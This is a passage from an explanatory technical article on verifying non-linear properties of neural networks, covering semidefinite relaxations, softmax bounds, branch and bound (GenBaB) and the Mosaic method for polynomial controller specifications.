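Low confidence therefore makes the property easier to satisfy, which could partly explain A's advantage over B. Training a network to resist larger perturbations can make it less confident. Qin and colleagues could prove that A's label stays the same within 8/255 for only 24.61% of test images. Many more satisfied the semantic property, either because A's mistakes stay within the right group or because A spreads its probability widely. They say the two models had similar accuracy, but they give no accuracy figures for CIFAR-10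 and no confidence figures. Low confidence could also help explain the tiny gap. If a network's logits barely change across the box, their exponentials are almost linear there and the relaxation is almost exact.

The digit network also had robust training and may show the same effect, though here low confidence makes the specification harder to satisfy. Suppose the classifier gives each of two pictures of a 5 an 80% chance of being a 5 and divides the other 20% evenly among the remaining digits. Its top choice is correct for both pictures, but the expected error in the sum is 1.03, just over the limit of 1. A network that is often right but unsure could therefore fail on many unperturbed sums, as this one did.

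A lower limit would not fully fix the semantic property. Any limit below 0.191 would reject the classifier that ignores the picture for every true label. But it would also reject a confident confusion of a cat with a deer, which are 0.21 apart, and the specification was meant to allow that sort of mistake. Requiring the total probability of all labels in the wrong group to stay below, say, 10% would be closer to the stated aim. The classifier that ignores the picture would fail this test because it puts 60% of its probability on animals when the picture shows a vehicle. Multiplying by the softmax denominator also turns this condition into a weighted sum of exponentials, so the same relaxation could handle it.

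Reviewers at ICLR 2019, the machine-learning conference where Qin and colleagues presented the work as a poster, were moderately favourable. The programmer shaohua0116 (2018) collected the ratings for 1,579 submissions in *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2019 OpenReview Data*. The paper's three ratings were 7, 5 and 7, an average of 6.33, compared with 6.61 for accepted papers and 5.15 for all submissions.

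## How have non-linear properties been verified since?

Most later methods still put an upper bound on F over a set of inputs. They differ mainly in which weakness of the 2019 relaxations they address.

### Semidefinite programs for larger networks

Qin and colleagues ran their image experiments on networks whose training had made them easier to verify. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) is about verifying networks without such training, on which the triangle relaxation performs poorly. For one MNIST classifier, a linear program proved ordinary robustness for only 0.4% of test images, although attacks failed on 95.2%.

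Their remedy was a semidefinite relaxation of the whole network. If c goes into a ReLU and d comes out, three conditions describe the ReLU exactly:

d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, and d(d − c) ≤ 0.

The first two conditions make d at least as large as both 0 and c, and the third then requires d to equal one of them. Since c is a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, the third condition contains products of different neurons. The semidefinite constraint can therefore tighten the bound here. It was redundant for the pendulum, where Qin and colleagues applied it only to the inputs and outputs.

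Standard semidefinite solvers need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons, or about 10 petabytes for 10,000 neurons. Dathathri and colleagues use a solver that avoids storing a large matrix. It gives each constraint a non-negative weight, and any choice of weights yields a valid upper bound on F, so the solver can lower the bound step by step and stop as soon as it is below zero. Each step needs the smallest eigenvalue of a large matrix, which an iterative method estimates by multiplying the matrix by one vector at a time. Forward and backward passes through the network compute these products, so memory grows only linearly with the number of neurons. The estimate could be slightly wrong, so the program computes the eigenvalue by a non-iterative method before it reports a final bound.

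For the MNIST classifier, the share of images proved robust rose from 0.4% to 87.8%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it rose from 5.8% to 39.6% at a radius of 2/255, while attacks failed on 53.0% of images. These proofs took up to three hours per image on a GPU, compared with about 10 seconds for the linear programs of 2019. The bounds also became looser as networks grew. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 2 million parameters, the solver proved 32.8% of images robust, while attacks failed on 64.0%.

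Robustness is a linear property, but Dathathri and colleagues also tested a quadratic property of a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from that list. Their specification limits the squared distance between the original and rebuilt pictures when someone perturbs the list. The limit, 40.97, is the median squared distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit with a different label.

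The solver proved this property for half of the 100 test pictures at a perturbation of about 0.5 standard deviations, while interval arithmetic proved it for half only at about 0.01. Interval arithmetic is a weak baseline, though. The squared distance contains no products of different outputs, so the chords that Qin and colleagues used for the pendulum would turn the problem into a linear program. Dathathri and colleagues did not compare their solver with that method, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement required semidefinite programming.

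### Tighter bounds on the softmax

The 2019 relaxation bounds each exponential separately and becomes loose when the logits can vary widely. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, found a way to treat the softmax exactly. Let c(y) be a weighted sum of the softmax probabilities for logits y, such as the expected semantic distance. For any list of weights λ,

max c(f(x)) ≤ max [c(y) − λ·y] + max λ·f(x),

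where x ranges over S and y over the box of possible logits. The inequality holds because the two λ terms cancel whenever y = f(x). The last term is a linear property of the network, which existing methods can bound. An optimiser then searches for the λ that gives the lowest total.

The remaining middle term contains the softmax. Berrada and colleagues prove that a computer can find its exact maximum in time proportional to 3^d for d labels. At the maximum, each logit is at its lower limit, at its upper limit, or at a point in between where the slope is zero, which gives three cases per label. Ten labels give 59,049 combinations, which a cluster of CPUs can check in milliseconds. A thousand labels would give about 10⁴⁷⁷, so the method suits only classifiers with few labels. It also covers only weighted sums of probabilities from a single output, which excludes the digit-sum property because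 that property multiplies probabilities from separate pictures.

An exact softmax does not make the whole bound exact, because the limits on the logits and the bound on the rest of the network can still be loose. Berrada and colleagues tested whether a classifier stays unsure about unfamiliar pictures, such as CIFAR-100 photographs shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10. Their networks switch neurons off at random, and the property is about the average probability over those choices. The score is the chance that the network is less confident about a random unfamiliar picture than about a random familiar one. When the unfamiliar pictures were perturbed, the guaranteed score for the largest network rose from 0% to 29.5%, while attacks brought the actual score down to 67.4%. The guarantee is still weak, because a network equally confident about every picture would score 50%, and the perturbation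 radius was only 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level.

The convex softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues avoid computation that grows exponentially with the number of labels. One version writes a probability as 1 divided by a sum of exponentials. The other takes the logarithm of that sum first and exponentiates afterwards. Wei and colleagues prove that the second version's upper bound on a probability is never worse than the first's, but with more than two labels its lower bound is sometimes worse.

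The bounds were applied to the Brier score, a quadratic measure of how far a classifier's probabilities are from the correct answer, by replacing its squares with chords. For groups of five CIFAR-10 networks and changes of up to 2/256 per pixel, the upper bound on the average score fell from 0.971 with earlier linear bounds to 0.917. On MNIST it fell from 0.138 to 0.131. These reductions were small given that each problem took five to nine times as long to solve.

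The new bounds helped more when the softmax was inside the network, as in the attention layers of a transformer. For one MNIST network with attention, the share of images proved robust rose from 30.0% to 71.6%. Errors in the middle of a network pass through the later layers, so tightening a bound there can have a larger effect.

Neither group tested its bounds on the expected semantic distance, so it is unknown how much they would improve on Qin and colleagues' method of multiplying through by the denominator.

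### Splitting the problem until the bounds are tight enough

A single relaxation sometimes leaves a true property undecided, as in the three-logit example with x between −1 and 1, where the relaxed maximum was +0.115. Branch and bound splits the input range into pieces and bounds each one separately. Splitting at 0 gives relaxed maxima of about −0.038 for the left half and −0.018 for the right. Both are negative, so the property holds on the whole range.

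Different parts of a range may need different numbers of splits. If x can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the search goes as follows:

| Range of x | Relaxed maximum of F | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | +0.819 | Split at 0 |
| −2 to 0 | −0.019 | Proved |
| 0 to 2 | +0.177 | Split at 1 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.018 | Proved |
| 1 to 2 | −0.493 | Proved |

The search also stops if it finds a counterexample. Splitting the input range works well when a network has only one input, but cutting the range of each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 inputs in half would create more than 10⁹²⁴ boxes. Verifiers for large networks therefore often split the ranges of individual neurons instead, and must choose which neuron to split and where. Until recently, most of this work dealt with ReLUs, which need only one split, at zero.

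*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to other functions with a method called GenBaB. GenBaB adds the specification to the end of the network's computation graph, which lists every operation. The verifier then bounds the exponentials, products or squares in F in the same way as the network's own operations. For a product of two variables, for example, GenBaB mixes two of the McCormick inequalities and adjusts the mixture to tighten the final bound. Users don't have to design a separate convex set for each new property, as long as the verifier supports the operations in it.

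To choose a neuron, GenBaB estimates how much each split would improve the final bound, reusing linear bounds from its first pass. It chooses the splitting point from a table that it computes once per network, whose entries minimise the area between the upper and lower lines. The midpoint is not always the best splitting point. In the three-logit example, splitting the range from −1 to 1 at 0.1 instead of 0 lowers the worse of the two bounds from −0.018 to −0.029.

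The choice of which neurons to split mattered most in their tests on 100 difficult CIFAR-10 robustness problems for a network with a sine activation function. Without splitting, the verifier solved 4 problems. A basic form of branch and bound solved 9, the better choice of neurons raised this to 56, and adding the table of splitting points raised it to 60.

Shi and colleagues also verified a non-linear property from outside image classification. A network takes the demand for electricity as input and proposes how power plants should operate. The specification concerns whether the plan breaks physical constraints, such as the balance between power supplied and power used, and those constraints involve sines, products and squares. Of the 23 problems, an attack found a counterexample to one, and GenBaB proved the other 22. It proved 16 without branching and 21 when it split only the ReLUs, with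 the same rule for choosing neurons, so splitting the other functions added one.

Branch and bound is not complete for every property. An exponential is curved on even the smallest range, so further splits reduce the relaxation error but never remove it. If the true maximum of F in the three-logit example were exactly zero instead of −0.05, the search would never end.

Boxes also represent some sets of inputs poorly. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2027), a manuscript that appeared in November 2026, considers control problems in which the permitted states form a region with slanted sides or a hole. One type of problem involves a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must fall as a system moves, which shows that the system settles down. The pendulum's energy property is closely related.

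Their method computes a linear upper bound on F over a box, as usual, but then maximises that bound only over the part of the box inside the region. In one example, a spacecraft approaches a docking port and must stay below a speed limit. The bound's maximum over the box was +23.1, at a corner outside the region. Within the region it was −0.82, which proved the condition without splitting the box. On the hardest region they tested, the method reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 47. The spacecraft has a conventional controller, but their other two test systems use neural Lyapunov functions.

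### Exact answers for polynomial properties

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced Mosaic, a sound and complete method for verifying polynomial properties of piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks. These properties can combine many polynomial conditions with "and" and "or".

Mosaic divides the inputs into regions, replaces each polynomial with piecewise-linear approximations, and gives the resulting problems to an existing verifier for linear properties. If the verifier finds no violation, the property holds. If it finds one, the violation may come from the approximation, so Mosaic takes the whole region around it where each ReLU stays either active or inactive. The network is a single linear function there. Substituting that function for the network leaves only the network's inputs as variables, and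 an exact solver for polynomials can then determine whether the region contains a genuine counterexample.

In the worst case, this exact step takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of inputs, so it is too slow for photographs. But controllers often have only a few inputs. Teuber and colleagues tested networks of 270 ReLUs each that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. They took the specification from an earlier proof that certain manoeuvres are always safe. Proving that a network's advice stays within those manoeuvres therefore proves that the aircraft will never collide, given the model of how they move.

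Each of the eight networks covered one previous instruction to the pilot, and the tests assumed that the other aircraft was in level flight. Two networks were safe for all inputs in the tested ranges, though the analysis left out the advice that no manoeuvre is necessary. The other six were unsafe, and Mosaic listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with counterexamples for each. In one case, a network told the pilot to climb and then reversed the instruction, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The analysis took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours per network. For one of the two safe networks, the linear approximation produced false counterexamples, so the proof needed the exact step.

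The pendulum property would suit Mosaic well, because the energy is a polynomial and the network is tiny. Mosaic also accepts polynomial conditions on the inputs, so a user could exclude the impossible states in which the rod has the wrong length. Mosaic cannot handle the softmax properties, because exponentials are not polynomials.

### Which non-linear properties do the standard formats allow?

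Verifiers share two file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for specifications. Ladner and colleagues report that the field's annual competition used both in 2026. Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ready-made verifiers accepted only linear specifications, but the 2023 competition had included the electricity problems, whose non-linear constraints are part of the computation graph along with the network. The same approach works for other properties, because "F is at most zero" is a linear specification if the graph's final output is F itself. In practice, a verifier is then limited by which operations it can bound.

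Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which Roy and colleagues described in May 2026, gives specifications a precise meaning that does not depend on a particular version of ONNX. According to the announcement, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, it also defines subsets of the specification language and a standard way for verifiers to report their capabilities. Users can therefore check whether a verifier supports the kind of specification they need.

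### How much of this work came from the 2019 paper?

The 2019 paper's clearest influence is on the semidefinite solver by Dathathri and colleagues. They cite the paper for the idea that a learned model should obey the laws of physics, and for conservation of energy as a quadratic specification. Four of the paper's nine authors also worked on the solver.

Five of the 2019 paper's nine authors also worked on the softmax method of Berrada and colleagues. That work does not cite the 2019 paper, but the shared authors make some influence likely. GenBaB looks like parallel work, because Shi and colleagues do not cite the 2019 paper either and took their bounding method from other research on bound propagation and general computation graphs.

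Teuber and colleagues cite Qin and colleagues' method as a contrast, because it is incomplete and does not handle arbitrary polynomial constraints. Five years after its publication, they still called the verification of non-linear specifications "a notoriously neglected topic". They were discussing safety proofs for controllers that act in continuous time, where verification had not progressed beyond simple linear controllers.
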